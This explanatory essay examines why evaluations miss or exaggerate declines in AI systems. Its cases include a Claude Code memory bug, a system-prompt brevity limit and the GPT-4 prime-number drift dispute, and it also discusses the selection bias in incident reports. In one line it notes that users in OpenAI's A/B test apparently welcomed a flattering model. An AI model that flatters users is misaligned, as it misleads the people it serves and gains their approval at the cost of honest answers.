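The complaints don't reliably measure the loss either. Anthropic had announced the change inside the product, so users may have been looking for signs of decline. From 26 March, the memory bug also affected some users. Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the alternatives more visible, perhaps because they were content with it or because people rarely change defaults.

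**The memory bug.** Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. To save costs, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning a single time whenever a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn in that session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

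The tests missed this bug because they did not create the situation that brings it out. A test that starts a new session and runs it without a long break never triggers the bug, so running more such tests would not help. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

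The bug had a second symptom, which could be detected without judging any answers. Each deletion stopped the system from reusing stored input, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. Counting how often the system reprocessed input might have revealed the bug while quality scores stayed flat.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to its automated code reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This was a single bug that Anthropic had already located, so the result shows little about how often either model would find others.

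To make Opus 4.7 less wordy, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

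The original tests may have had no tasks on which brevity does harm, or too few tasks to detect a decline. With a success rate of 80% and 500 independent tasks per version, the minimum detectable effect is about 7 percentage points, so the tests would usually miss a real fall of 3 points. Detecting that fall 80% of the time would take about 2,800 tasks per version.

Anthropic does not disclose how many evaluations it ran in the broader search or the margin of error for the 3% drop, so the drop may be a false alarm from repeated testing. The matching drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, but this evidence is weaker if both models did the same tasks. Withdrawing the instruction was still a reasonable precaution because it had little downside.

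### When the test exaggerates a decline

The opposite error is mistaking a feature of the test for a decline in the system. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 500 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

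However, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. They gave the models another 500 numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check. The table shows what would happen if GPT-4's answers did not depend on the number.

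| Version | Accuracy on primes | Accuracy on composites | Accuracy on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | 2.4% | 50% |
| June | 2.4% | 97.6% | 50% |

On an equal mix of primes and composites, the score would have stayed exactly the same even though the model had reversed nearly all its answers. The test with only primes detected the change but made it look as if the model had lost an ability.

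Chen, Zaharia and Zou added composite numbers in a revised version of their paper and still found that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen, from 84% to 51%. Narayanan and Kapoor may have reached a different result in their critique because they excluded composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise. The way GPT-4 answered also changed. In March it followed the instruction to reason step by step and averaged 821 characters per answer, but in June it typically replied with a single word.

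A similar dispute arose over programming. On 50 problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for only the code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed. With only 50 problems, the improvement over March is uncertain (p is about 0.06 if the two sets of answers are treated as independent).

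Strict rules about format affected other results too. When the researchers asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, mainly because the June version capitalised the first letter of its answer. In a test of a question-answering agent, GPT-4 seemed to improve from 1.2% to 37.8%, probably in part because the agent's software often could not read the March version's answers.

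Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capabilities, but agreed that its behaviour had changed. The formatting marks are a serious change for an operator whose software expects plain code, even if the code inside them is better. The figures of 97.6% and 2.4% are therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but not that it lost mathematical ability.

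The same study contains a clearer example of behaviour changing while a summary figure barely moved. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of 1,506 opinion-survey questions in both March and June, but 27% of its opinions were different. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also ran each version twice, a comparison missing from the repeated moral dilemmas described earlier. Only 2.8% of answers differed between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version, so randomness cannot explain most of the change. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, as the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones.

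### What published failures leave out

Companies write incident reports after they find a failure. They rarely write one about a change that evaluations caught before release, and they cannot write one about a change that nobody noticed. The reports therefore show how evaluations fail, but they are not evidence of how often evaluations fail.

In a hypothetical example, one developer makes 100 harmful changes and its evaluations stop 96 of them, while another makes 10 and its evaluations stop 6. Each publishes four incident reports, so their public records look the same, even though the first developer's evaluations missed 4% of harmful changes and the second's missed 40%.

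Published cases also over-represent changes that users notice, such as Thai characters in an English answer or an assistant that forgets what it was doing. Users are less likely to notice slightly worse advice on a subject they don't know well, and they may welcome flattery, as those in OpenAI's A/B test apparently did.

User complaints alone cannot make up for evaluations that miss changes. Willison (2025) found the August 2025 fault in Opus 4.1 notable partly because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. A year earlier, Anthropic answered complaints about Claude by saying that it had not changed the 3.5 Sonnet model or the software that ran it, and that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem (Willison, 2024). That answer may have been correct. But in 2026, Anthropic's evaluations and internal use at first failed to reproduce faults that turned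 out to be real, so failing to reproduce a problem is weak evidence that users are mistaken.

Estimating how often an evaluation misses failures requires a list of known failures, including those it caught. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey of seven ways AI agents fail in production, in which no standard metric detected more than two. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

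Controlled experiments can also show what happens to a monitoring signal when performance is known to have fallen. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracked models through long conversations in which their accuracy dropped within the first 20 turns. Their replies became more alike and stayed coherent, so an alarm triggered by falling coherence or stability would not have gone off. Unlike incident reports, these studies give the total number of failures against which misses can be counted, but that total covers only failures the researchers chose to include. The two-out-of-seven result applies to Pandey's list, and nobody knows how closely that list matches the mix of changes in real systems.
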